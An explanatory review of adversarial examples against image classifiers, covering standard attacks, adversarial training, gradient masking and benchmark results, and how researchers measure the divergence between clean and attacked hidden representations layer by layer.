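# Divergence between clean and adversarial representations in the hidden layers of neural networks

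## What is an adversarial example, and what is a hidden representation?

An adversarial example is an input to a neural network, usually an image, that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the network get it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in 2013, and nobody has found a complete fix since. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such attacks, gives a typical case in which the image classifier VGG-19 labels a photograph "robin" with 98.23% confidence. It assigns the photograph to another class after a change of at most 4/255 of the brightness range per pixel, which is too small for a human to see.

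A network computes a series of intermediate results, one per layer, as it turns an image into a label. The changed image produces different intermediate results from the original. Representation divergence is the general name for this difference, however it is measured. Some researchers think it is the main reason attacks succeed and that reducing it is the solution.

### A classifier as a chain of layers

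Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). Each pixel has three colour values, so an image $x$ is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1.

Consider a small classifier for these images with four layers. Layer 1 multiplies the 3,072 numbers by a matrix of learned weights $W_1$, adds a learned vector $b_1$, and replaces every negative result with zero. The output is a list of 512 numbers. Layers 2 and 3 apply the same operation with their own weights, and their outputs have 256 and 128 numbers:

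$$z_l(x) = \max\{W_l\, z_{l-1}(x) + b_l,\ 0\} \quad \text{for } l = 1, 2, 3, \qquad z_0(x) = x.$$

The vector $z_l(x)$ is the representation of $x$ at layer $l$. It is called "hidden" because it is neither the input nor the output. Papers also call its entries activations or latent features.

Layer 4 skips the step that removes negative numbers and produces ten scores, one per class. These are the logits, $f(x) = W_4\, z_3(x) + b_4$, and the predicted class is the one with the highest logit. (A confidence such as the robin's 98.23% is the same set of scores converted into probabilities.) Suppose that a photograph of a horse gets a logit of 6.0 for horse, 4.5 for deer and less for everything else. The margin is the correct logit minus the highest of the others,

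$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x),$$

where $y$ is the correct class. Here it is 1.5. A positive margin means a correct answer, and a negative one an error.

The same scheme applies to the larger networks in the literature. Many are WideResNets, whose names give their depth and width. WideResNet-28-10, for example, has 28 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic design. These networks contain shortcuts that add the input of a block of layers to its output, but if each block is counted as a single layer, the network is still a chain in which each layer feeds the next.

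### The perturbation budget and the main attacks

An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image and submits $x' = x + \delta$. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits the size of $\delta$, since otherwise the attacker could replace the horse with a picture of a deer. The usual choice for CIFAR-10 is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$, which means that each of the image's 3,072 numbers may change by at most 8/255, or about 3% of its range. All of them may change at once, so the Euclidean length of $\delta$ can reach about 1.74. In the running example, an attack succeeds if some permitted $\delta$ lowers the horse logit to, say, 4.2 and raises the deer logit to 4.9, which makes the margin −0.7.

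Guo and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, where the attacker has the network's architecture and weights, from black-box attacks, where the attacker has only inputs and outputs. White-box attacks usually use the loss $\mathcal{L}$, the number that training minimizes, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a single-step white-box attack. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, whose sign at each pixel value shows whether increasing or decreasing that value would raise the loss, and moves every pixel value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises it: $x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x), y))$. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other change within the budget would raise it more.

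The loss is not linear, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the update as

$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}\big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta^{t-1}), y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, the starting point $\delta^0$ is random, and "proj" pulls any pixel value that has left the budget back to its edge. In their notation FGSM is simply the case of one step.

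The Carlini-Wagner attack instead looks for the smallest change that produces an error. It minimises the size of $\delta$ plus a penalty that remains positive until a wrong logit exceeds the correct one. *AdaGAT* (2025) traces a family of optimisation-based attacks to it. Other researchers use only the logit-based penalty and run PGD on it, as Bartoldson and colleagues do with 40 steps in their scaling experiments.

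Each of these attacks has settings that an evaluator can get wrong through carelessness or wishful thinking, and AutoAttack leaves few of those choices open. It is a fixed set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports results for each one separately. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and one of these targets particular wrong classes. FAB searches for a nearby point on the other side of the decision boundary. Square is a black-box attack that tries random square patches and needs no gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The same paper shows why this matters. A face classifier trained with a privacy defence kept 88.8% accuracy under Square but 0.9% under untargeted Auto-PGD, at nearly the same budget of 0.031.

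Robust accuracy always depends on the attack, and a stronger attack can only lower it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports one CIFAR-10 network that classifies 83.71% of clean images correctly, 51.98% under FGSM, 46.74% under 10 steps of PGD and 45.91% under 40 steps. Adding steps to the same attack eventually has little effect, but a different attack can lower accuracy much further. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), the accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 falls from 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD to 42.43% under AutoAttack, a drop larger than many of the improvements that defence papers report.

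### Adversarial training

The most successful defence consists in training the network on attacked images. Adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and the expectation runs over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the worst permitted change for the network as it currently is. The outer minimum is the defender's: adjust the weights so that even the worst change does little harm. In practice a program runs PGD on each batch of training images, updates the weights on the result, and starts again with new attacks on the updated network. Ten steps of size 2/255 are the common recipe for CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues put the cost of such a training iteration at nine times that of an ordinary one.

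Adversarial training needs a strong enough inner attack. FGSM takes much less compute than PGD, and training on FGSM examples sometimes works, but the network's robustness can also collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that a network trained this way at a budget of 12/255 had 80.23% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models with normally trained models of the same or a similar architecture, and the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.59 percentage points lower on average.

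### Gradient masking and the current record

A defence can also score well by disrupting the attack, which is easier than making the network robust. FGSM, PGD and most of AutoAttack follow the gradient. If a defence makes the gradient vanish or fills it with noise, these attacks miss adversarial examples that a different search could find, and the measured robust accuracy rises. This is called gradient masking, and many published defences have turned out to rely on it.

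Researchers check for it in several ways. One is to remove the attack's budget. An attacker who can change every pixel at will should reduce accuracy to zero, but *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found a ballot classifier that still scored 16% under an iterative gradient attack with effectively no limit. Another is to compare attacks that use gradients with black-box attacks, which don't. A black-box attacker has less information and should do worse, so if it does better, something is wrong with the gradients. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) identified two such defences this way. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) made the same comparison using an attack that estimates the gradient from 16 samples, and found signs of the problem in only one type of model. The most demanding check is an adaptive attack, which an evaluator designs to defeat the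 particular defence.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, combines AutoAttack with adaptive attacks where they exist, and lists the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has obtained for each model. It does not admit defences that rely on randomness or on an optimisation loop at test time, because, as Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, explain, adaptive attacks frequently break them and a proper evaluation is expensive. These are the reference points for CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$:

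| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% | RobustBench |
| PGD adversarial training, Madry and colleagues (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | RobustBench |
| Average of 98 robust models | 87.49% | 53.44% | Bunzel |
| Best model on the leaderboard, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |

The record of 73.71% belongs to Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained a very large network on 300 million synthetic images. It led the leaderboard in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked it first in June. Two higher numbers have been reported. One is from Wu, Song and colleagues, whose *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* reports 74.97% under AutoAttack for an adversarially trained transformer, a different type of network. They measured this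 themselves, and the April leaderboard does not include it. I don't expect masking there, since the method is ordinary adversarial training at a larger scale, but I would welcome an outside test.

The other number, 75.28%, comes from MeanSparse, an operator inserted into a trained network to flatten small variations in the activations. Its inventors added it to the record-holding network, which seemed to raise accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.5 percentage points. An attack adapted to the operator lowered the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the network's accuracy without MeanSparse, but Bunzel still quotes the uncorrected number.

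Older results can be judged against a robust accuracy of about 74%. The highest achievable accuracy is probably below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolate from their training runs to a ceiling near 90%. In a small study, they estimate that people also level off at about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth of those images no longer fit their original label.

### The hypothesis, and three claims inside it

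Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020) give the clearest published statement of the view that hidden representations cause adversarial vulnerability. In *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, they conjecture that networks are vulnerable mainly because the perturbation distorts their latent features (their hidden representations). In their account, the perturbation passes from the input through the layers, where some features amplify it and others hardly change. They argue that the network would not make the error if any layer suppressed the perturbation, and they built a training method around this idea.

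The conjecture combines a description (the representations of clean and adversarial inputs diverge), an explanation (the network fails because they diverge) and a prediction (reducing the divergence will make the network more robust). Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The network gives the horse image and its adversarial version different labels, so their representations must differ at every layer. Each layer depends only on the layer before it. If the two images had the same representation at layer 2, they would also have the same representation at layer 3, the same logits, and the same label. Experiments can measure how large the difference is, where it grows, and whether harmless changes of the same size, such as random noise, produce a smaller difference.

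The same reasoning vindicates the remark about suppression, but only for complete suppression. Partial suppression is harder to judge, because the margin depends on the direction of the shift as well as its size. In the running example, the horse logit minus the deer logit changes by

$$(w_{\text{horse}} - w_{\text{deer}}) \cdot (z_3(x') - z_3(x)),$$

where $w_{\text{horse}}$ and $w_{\text{deer}}$ are the rows of $W_4$ for the two classes. Suppose that the difference between these rows is a vector of length 1. A shift in $z_3$ of length 1.5 that points straight against it uses up the whole margin. A shift ten times as long, at right angles to it, leaves the contest between horse and deer exactly where it was. Anyone who wants to explain the failure by the amount of divergence therefore has to show that the amount matters, and not just the small part of it that lies along the directions the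 last layer uses.

The intervention could succeed even if the explanation were wrong, since a training method that reduces divergence may also change other things about the network. It could also fail even if divergence matters, for instance if training suppressed the effect of one attack but left the network vulnerable to another. Only robust accuracy under strong and, where possible, adaptive attacks can show whether the intervention works. The leaderboard gives some reason for caution, since it lists a 2019 defence whose title refers to "restricting the hidden space" of the network at 89.16% accuracy on clean images and 0.28% under AutoAttack.

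## How is the distance between clean and adversarial representations measured?

Researchers have no standard way to measure representation divergence. Some compare an adversarial image with its own clean version, some with ordinary images of the classes involved, and others compare a whole set of clean representations with a whole set of adversarial ones. The choice matters because one can easily alter a network so that one score halves and another rises fivefold while every prediction stays the same. Like robust accuracy, every score also depends on the attack and its budget.

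### Comparing an image with its own clean version

Madaan and colleagues use the most direct measure, which they call vulnerability. For a single feature (entry $k$ of the representation at layer $l$) it is the average absolute change over the dataset:

$$v_{lk} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\big|z_{lk}(x) - z_{lk}(x')\big|.$$

They then average over the $N_l$ features of the layer, and over the $L-2$ hidden layers of the network:

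$$\bar v_l = \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{k=1}^{N_l} v_{lk}, \qquad V = \frac{1}{L-2}\sum_{l=1}^{L-2} \bar v_l.$$

The paper describes $V$ as a sum, but its formula is an average, so a network doesn't score higher just because it has more features. Summing the absolute changes without averaging gives the L1 distance between the two representations.

The L1 distance depends on the scale of a layer's output, which can change without affecting the network's predictions. Suppose a layer has two features, and its representation is (2, 0) for a clean image and (1, 1) for the adversarial version. The L1 distance is 1 + 1 = 2. Now suppose we halve the layer's weights and constants and double the weights of the next layer. Halving a number before or after ReLU, the step that replaces negative numbers with zero, gives the same result, so the layer's output is halved and the next layer computes exactly what it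 did before. Every prediction stays the same, but the representations are now (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and the L1 distance is 1. Dividing the distance by the size of the clean representation removes this dependence on scale, since the relative distance is 2/2 = 1 before the change and 1/1 = 1 after it.

A lower vulnerability score can mean that a network is more stable or merely that its activations are smaller. The same problem arises inside a single network, where the layers with the largest activations dominate the average $V$.

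Pruning lowers the score too. Madaan and colleagues assign zero vulnerability to removed features, and they note that a sparser network is less vulnerable by their definition. But in their CIFAR-10 results, a lower score did not always mean greater robustness. Pruning without adversarial training reduced a network's score from 0.077 to 0.037, below the 0.050 of an unpruned, adversarially trained network. Yet the pruned network had 14.30% accuracy under PGD, compared with 49.85% for the adversarially trained one.

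Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, apply nearly the same formula to convolutional networks. A layer in such a network produces a stack of grids, called channels, and each channel holds the responses of one small filter at every position in the image. Zhang and colleagues treat a whole channel as one neuron. If $a_m(x)$ is the grid of $n$ numbers that channel $m$ produces for an image, its neuron sensitivity is the L1 distance between the clean and adversarial grids, divided by $n$ and averaged over the dataset:

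$$\sigma_m = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\big\|a_m(x) - a_m(x')\big\|_1.$$

They use it to rank the channels of a layer and pick out the most sensitive tenth. The ranking doesn't account for the weights that later layers apply to each channel, so a channel can rank high and have little influence on the output. Zhang and colleagues checked this in the layer just before the logits, where they could calculate how much each channel contributes to the logit of the wrong class. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between sensitivity and contribution was positive but moderate, between 0.36 and 0.53 depending on the class.

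To compare layers, they divide by the size of the clean output, and call the result the sensitivity ratio:

$$\rho_m = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\big\|a_m(x) - a_m(x')\big\|_1}{\big\|a_m(x)\big\|_1}\right].$$

Computing the ratio separately for each channel keeps it unchanged when individual channels are rescaled, which can change a relative distance for the whole layer. In the earlier example, the clean representation is (2, 0) and the adversarial one is (1, 1). Dividing only the first feature by ten and multiplying the weights applied to it by ten leaves the predictions unchanged. The representations become (0.2, 0) and (0.1, 1), so the relative distance for the whole layer rises from 1 to 1.1/0.2 = 5.5, while the ratio for the first feature stays at 0.5.

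The second feature has no ratio, however, because its clean value is zero. This is a practical problem because ReLU sets many values to zero. Suppose that before the ReLU, a channel has the values (−2, −1, −3, 0.1) for the clean image and (−1, 1, −2, 1.1) for the adversarial one. The L1 distance is 5, the absolute clean values sum to 6.1, and the ratio is 0.82. After the ReLU, the values are (0, 0, 0, 0.1) and (0, 1, 0, 1.1). The distance falls to 2, but the ratio rises to 20 because the clean values now sum to only 0.1.

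This probably explains why, in a normally trained VGG-16 at a budget of 2/255, the ratio jumps from 1.09 after the twelfth convolution to 20.60 after the ReLU that follows it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ReLU layers amplify the perturbation. But a ReLU can never increase the difference between two numbers, so the jump has to come from the denominator or from any rescaling step between the convolution and the ReLU. The ratio after this ReLU is also erratic. It is lower at a budget of 7/255 (17.29) than at 2/255, as happens when a few images with tiny denominators dominate an average.

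Steinberg and Munro (2022), in *Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks*, choose a safer denominator. They divide the distance between the two versions of an image by the average distance between different clean images at the same layer:

$$D_l(x) = \frac{d\big(z_l(x),\, z_l(x')\big)}{\text{average of } d\big(z_l(x_i),\, z_l(x_j)\big) \text{ over all pairs } i \neq j}.$$

A value of 1 means that the attack has moved the image as far as its distance from a typical other image. The average distance between images is close to zero only if the layer maps all images to almost the same point. Steinberg and Munro calculated this average from the 9,267 CIFAR-10 test images that their network classified correctly (42,934,011 pairs). They calculated it separately at ten places in the network because representations can occupy a much larger volume at one layer than at another, and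 raw distances would mostly reflect that difference in volume.

For $d$ they use the Euclidean distance $\|u - v\|$ and, separately, the cosine distance

$$1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which depends only on the angle between the two vectors. A representation that doubles in length without turning has moved a cosine distance of zero, though its logits will change and the predicted class may too. Steinberg and Munro found that the normalised Euclidean figures were higher than the cosine figures everywhere except at the final output, and suggested that this property might be the reason. Part of the gap is simple arithmetic. For vectors of equal length, the cosine distance is proportional to the square of the Euclidean distance, so an attack that covers 0.3 of the typical Euclidean distance covers only about 0.09 of the typical cosine distance. Figures from two papers that use different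 distances are therefore not comparable, even if both papers normalise them.

Steinberg and Munro counted only successful attacks, which left 7,710 images for FGSM and all 9,267 for Carlini-Wagner. Their figures for the two attacks therefore describe slightly different sets of images, and they can't show whether representations move less when an attack fails. The denominator also includes both pairs from the same class and pairs from different classes. An image that moves a normalised distance of 0.5 could stay well inside the region of its own class or leave it, depending on how tightly the classes cluster at that layer.

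### Comparing an image with the classes

Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, measure distances to the classes themselves. They worked with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and made ten adversarial versions of each validation image, each aimed at a different wrong class. For an image of class $y$ that the attack pushes towards class $y^*$, they calculate

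$$r_1 = \frac{\bar d\big(\phi(x'), \{\phi(x)\}_y\big)}{\bar d\big(\{\phi(x)\}_y, \{\phi(x)\}_y\big)}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{\bar d\big(\phi(x'), \{\phi(x)\}_{y^*}\big)}{\bar d\big(\{\phi(x)\}_y, \{\phi(x)\}_{y^*}\big)},$$

where $\phi$ is the representation at the last convolutional layer, $\{\phi(x)\}_y$ is the set of representations of real images of class $y$, and $\bar d$ is the average Euclidean distance over all pairs. An ordinary image of class $y$ has an average of 1 on both. If $r_1$ is above 1, the adversarial image is further from its own class than members of that class usually are from one another. If $r_2$ is below 1, it is closer to the target class than images of its own class usually are.

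A high $r_1$ and a low $r_2$ don't by themselves show that the adversarial image is nearer to the wrong class than to its own, because the two ratios have different denominators. For the network ResNet-18, the averages are 1.34 and 0.76. If images of the same class are typically 10 units apart and images of the two different classes 20 units apart, the adversarial image is 13.4 units from its own class and 15.2 from the target class, so it's still closer to its own. Dong and colleagues word their conclusion carefully enough to avoid claiming that the image is nearer to the wrong class.

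Neither ratio uses the clean version of the same image. If the clean photograph was already unusual for its class, $r_1$ will be high before any attack. An attack could also move an image a long way across the region of its class, or towards the middle of it, without raising $r_1$. The ratios are therefore better measures of where adversarial images end up than of how far they have moved.

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, dispense with distances in the final score and count labels. Their method finds, at every layer, the $k$ training images whose representations are most similar to that of the input, with similarity measured by cosine. Let $\Omega_l(x)$ be the list of their labels at layer $l$. The nonconformity of the input with a candidate class $j$ is the number of neighbours, over all layers, that have some other label:

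$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{l} \#\{i \in \Omega_l(x) : i \neq j\}.$$

Suppose that an attack turns a photograph of a horse into a "deer" for a network with three hidden layers, and that $k$ is 75, the value that Papernot and McDaniel use. The neighbours might look like this:

| | Horse | Deer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 40 | 12 | 23 |
| Layer 2 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Layer 3 | 5 | 65 | 5 |

Of the 225 neighbours, 107 are deer, so the nonconformity with "deer" is 118. To judge whether 118 is high, Papernot and McDaniel set aside several hundred labelled images, calculate the nonconformity of each with its correct class, and find the share that scores at least as high as the new input. If 3% of these images score 118 or more, "deer" gets a value of 0.03. They compute this value for every class, predict the class with the highest value, and call that value the prediction's credibility. Low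 credibility suggests that the training data do not support the prediction.

The counts also show roughly where the image moves from the correct class to the wrong one, in this case between the second and third layers. Papernot and McDaniel argue that this shift must always happen somewhere, because the input begins in the correct class and the output is in the wrong one. The method needs no clean version of the image, so researchers can use it on an input without knowing whether it is an attack.

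However, label counts are a coarse measure of movement. An image's representation can move a long way while its neighbours are all horses, leaving the count unchanged, and then a small further move can change most of the labels. The first layers respond to simple features such as edges and colours, so even a clean image of a horse may have many dogs or trucks among its neighbours there. The comparison with normal images corrects for this in the total, but not in the count for a single layer. The network also doesn't classify by nearest neighbours, so the majority label at a layer may not match the class that the later layers produce from the same representation.

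### Comparing whole sets with CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2019, gives a single score for two whole sets of representations. Put the representations of $N$ clean images into a matrix $R$, with one row per image and one column per feature, and put those of the adversarial versions into $R'$ in the same order. Subtract from each column its own average. Linear CKA is then

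$$\mathrm{CKA}(R, R') = \frac{\|R'^{\top} R\|_F^2}{\|R^{\top} R\|_F\,\|R'^{\top} R'\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. There are versions with other similarity functions, but *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes the linear one as the near-universal choice.

Another way to understand the formula is to make a table for each set that lists how similar every image is to every other. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. A score of 1 means that both sets arrange the images in the same pattern. Shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling either set does not change the score.

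These properties are useful for comparing two separately trained networks, whose features have an arbitrary order and scale. CKA can detect the similarity between corresponding layers of two such networks, which several earlier measures failed to do. But clean and adversarial images pass through the same network, so a shift or rotation between their representations is a real change, because the next layer applies the same weights to both.

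A layer with only one feature makes this obvious. Suppose that three clean images have scores of 1, 2 and 3, and that the network answers "yes" above 0 and "no" below. An attack lowers every score by 4, to −3, −2 and −1. All three decisions flip. After subtracting the averages, both sets are (−1, 0, 1), and

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{2^2}{2 \times 2} = 1.$$

By this measure nothing has happened. The L1 distance, in contrast, is 4 for every image.

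*The Confidence Score* (2026) explains that plain kernel alignment, the older measure on which CKA builds, is sensitive to the average, and that the inventors of the centred version subtracted the average to remove this sensitivity. For adversarial examples, the subtraction also removes any part of the attack's effect that is common to all images. The size of that part will vary with the attack, and it could well be substantial if an attacker pushes every image towards the same wrong class.

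A few images can also dominate CKA, as Nguyen and colleagues reported in 2022. If an attack changes four clean scores from 1, 2, 3 and 100 to −1, −2, −3 and 100, three of the four decisions flip. But CKA is 0.999, because almost all the variation in both sets comes from the one extreme image.

The usual estimate of CKA can also be inflated when the number of images is limited, according to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). For two independent sets of Gaussian noise with $N$ images and $D$ features, the estimate is about $D/(D+N)$. The network that Steinberg and Munro used has 65,536 features at an early layer and 512 near the end. With 1,000 images, noise would score about 0.98 at the early layer and 0.34 at the later one, so similarity would seem to decline with depth even though the two sets are unrelated. Real activations are more regular than noise, and the error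 matters less when two sets really are similar, but a comparison across layers of very different widths should use the unbiased version of CKA, in which a score near zero means no more agreement than chance would produce.

CKA describes the overall arrangement of the images and can miss structure among close neighbours, which *The Confidence Score* mentions as a known weakness. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) used a variant called frame CKA, which is sensitive to smaller-scale structure, and found differences between models with and without adversarial training that are hard to detect with standard CKA. This weakness is worrying for adversarial examples because their perturbations are small by design.

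A low score can also be misleading. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute exactly the same function while the linear CKA between their representations is close to zero. One cause is that CKA changes when some features are scaled more than others, although it is unaffected by rescaling the whole layer by the same factor.

The simplest way to use CKA and similar scores on attacked images is to compare clean and adversarial representations at the same layer. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) extends this comparison to every combination of layers. *Inference Time Evidences of Adversarial Attacks for Forensic on Transformers* (2023) instead compares the layers of a network with one another, once on clean images and once on attacked ones, and adds up the differences between the two tables. This shows whether an attack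 disturbs the relations between layers, not how far the representations have moved. The same paper notes that CKA is a statistic for a set of inputs and has no value for a single image. Its tests used batches of four, the smallest possible size.

### A second look at similarity between robust models

A well-known 2022 result by Jones and colleagues rested largely on CKA. They reported that adversarially trained networks develop highly similar representations even if their architectures differ, and summed this up as "if you've trained one you've trained them all". Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) retested the claim in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* because of published problems with CKA, including that a few images can dominate the score. Cui and colleagues had found that the choice of inputs can determine the scores in early layers, and Davari and colleagues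 had found that the scores are brittle. The original experiments had also used only ImageNet and had given little attention to whether the networks make the same predictions.

Klabunde and colleagues compared pairs of networks at the layer just before the classifier, using CKA and three other measures. The Procrustes distance rotates one set of representations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left:

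$$\min_Q \|RQ - R'\|_F,$$

where $Q$ may be any rotation or reflection, and both sets are first centred and scaled to the same size. The Jaccard similarity looks only at neighbours. It finds the ten nearest neighbours of each image in both sets, divides the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either, and averages over the images. If the two lists share six images, for example, the value is 6/14, or 0.43. The last measure, representation topology divergence, compares the shapes that the two sets of points form, and has no fixed scale.

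On ImageNet, all four measures showed that representations become more similar as networks become more robust, so the main finding was not an artefact of CKA. Some of the measures gave lower similarity than Jones and colleagues had found. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, however, only the Jaccard similarity still correlated significantly with robustness when the networks were given ordinary images.

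The trend did hold on all three datasets for a special kind of image, to which robust networks responded in increasingly similar ways. Klabunde and colleagues make these images by starting with a photograph from a different class than the target photograph and adjusting it until a network represents the two almost identically. The result contains the features that this network relies on, and fewer features that merely tend to occur with them.

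By contrast, more robust networks agreed with one another less often in their predictions on ordinary images. The disagreement seemed to come from the final classifiers, since training new ones on the same representations made the networks agree more. Klabunde and colleagues had first suspected that the networks had different representations of the images they disagreed about, but CKA, Procrustes and the topological measure all gave higher similarity for those images than for the ones on which the networks agreed. The Jaccard similarity was lower, but by less than one neighbour in ten.

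These experiments compared different networks on the same images, so they don't directly test CKA on clean and adversarial versions. They do show that high similarity can coexist with different decisions in practice, not only in the three-number example. The additional measures would also miss the change in that example, because all four are unaffected by shifts, rotations and changes of scale and would score the three flipped images as unchanged. Klabunde and colleagues recommend using such scores for exploration and checking any conclusion with other experiments.

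The best default for comparing clean and adversarial images in one network seems to be the distance between matched pairs, divided by the typical distance between clean images. It keeps the shifts that CKA removes and avoids the tiny denominators of the sensitivity ratio, but it does not show whether the representation moves in a direction that reduces the margin. In the table, "both" means that the same change applies to the clean and adversarial representations, and "either" means that it may apply to one of them alone.

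| Measure | Changes that leave it the same | Main pitfalls |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability; neuron sensitivity | Shifting both | Falls when activations shrink; pruning can lower vulnerability without adding robustness |
| Sensitivity ratio | Rescaling a channel in both | Explodes when the clean activations are near zero, especially after a ReLU |
| Euclidean distance over typical distance | Shifting, rotating or uniformly rescaling both | The typical distance mixes pairs from the same class and from different classes |
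| Cosine distance over typical distance | Rotating both; changing the length of either vector | Misses changes in length; small values look smaller than Euclidean ones |
| $r_1$ and $r_2$ | Shifting, rotating or uniformly rescaling the whole layer | Different denominators; no comparison with the image's own clean version |
| Labels of nearest neighbours | Any movement that keeps the same neighbour labels | Coarse; labels are mixed in early layers even for clean images |
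| Linear CKA | Shifting, rotating or uniformly rescaling either set | Misses shifts that flip every decision; sensitive to extreme images and small samples |
| Procrustes distance | Shifting, rotating or uniformly rescaling either set | Misses the same shifts as CKA |
| Jaccard similarity | Shifting, rotating or uniformly rescaling either set; any distortion that keeps the same neighbours | Misses the same shifts as CKA; depends on the number of neighbours |

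## How far apart are the two representations at each layer?

In a network with standard training, clean and adversarial representations are close in the early layers and far apart in the last ones. Six studies of convolutional image classifiers found this pattern, using five different measures. Adversarial training makes the gap much smaller but does not close it. The studies disagree on where the divergence begins, mostly because they measured it differently.

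### Standard training

Steinberg and Munro recorded the representations of images at ten checkpoints in a ResNet-18 with 92.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Checkpoint 1 is the image itself, checkpoints 2 to 6 are in the convolutional layers, and checkpoint 7 comes after a pooling step that leaves 512 numbers. Checkpoint 8 is the ten logits, checkpoint 9 is evidently those logits converted into probabilities, and checkpoint 10 is the predicted class, written as a 1 for that class and 0 for the others.

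The average normalised distance between the clean and adversarial representations mostly grew with depth under all three attacks tested. FGSM, with a budget of 3/255, fooled the network on 83.20% of the images it had classified correctly. The basic iterative method (essentially PGD without the random start) had the same budget and fooled it on 99.71%. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no fixed budget, succeeded every time.

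Steinberg and Munro published plots instead of numbers, but the two ends of the curve are easy to estimate. A budget of 3/255 allows a perturbation with a Euclidean length of at most 0.65, while two random CIFAR-10 photographs are roughly 20 apart, so the normalised distance starts at about 0.03. At checkpoint 10, two different predictions are always $\sqrt{2}$ apart, and about nine in ten pairs of clean images have different predictions, so the normalised distance must be about 1.1 for any successful attack. Steinberg and Munro counted only successful attacks, which guaranteed this final value. Their finding is how the distance changes between the two ends.

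How the distance grows across the layers depends on the attack. It rose most smoothly with the basic iterative method. With FGSM it jumped between the logits and the probabilities, and with Carlini-Wagner it jumped between the probabilities and the predicted class. The Carlini-Wagner jump makes sense because that attack tends to stop when the wrong class is barely ahead. Suppose the network is almost certain that a clean photograph shows a horse, and gives the attacked version a probability of 0.49 for horse and 0.51 for deer. The distance between the two sets of probabilities is 0.72, about half the maximum of $\sqrt{2}$. Choosing the more probable class for each image then raises the distance to that maximum.

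Carlini-Wagner also moved the intermediate representations least, but its input perturbations were probably much smaller. Steinberg and Munro rounded the other attacked images to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file, but not the Carlini-Wagner images, because rounding would have essentially undone the attack. Even so, the result shows that a network can make an error after relatively little movement in its hidden layers.

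The average distance fell only once, between checkpoint 7 and checkpoint 8, the logits. Steinberg and Munro point out that checkpoint 8 follows a linear step, whereas most of the earlier checkpoints follow a convolution and a ReLU. One possible reason for the fall is that ten logits can depend on at most ten directions in a representation of 512 numbers, so this step removes any movement outside those directions. The normalised distance will fall if a larger share of the attack's movement lies outside those directions than is the case for ordinary differences between photographs. In that case, some of the divergence in the last hidden layer has no effect on the prediction.

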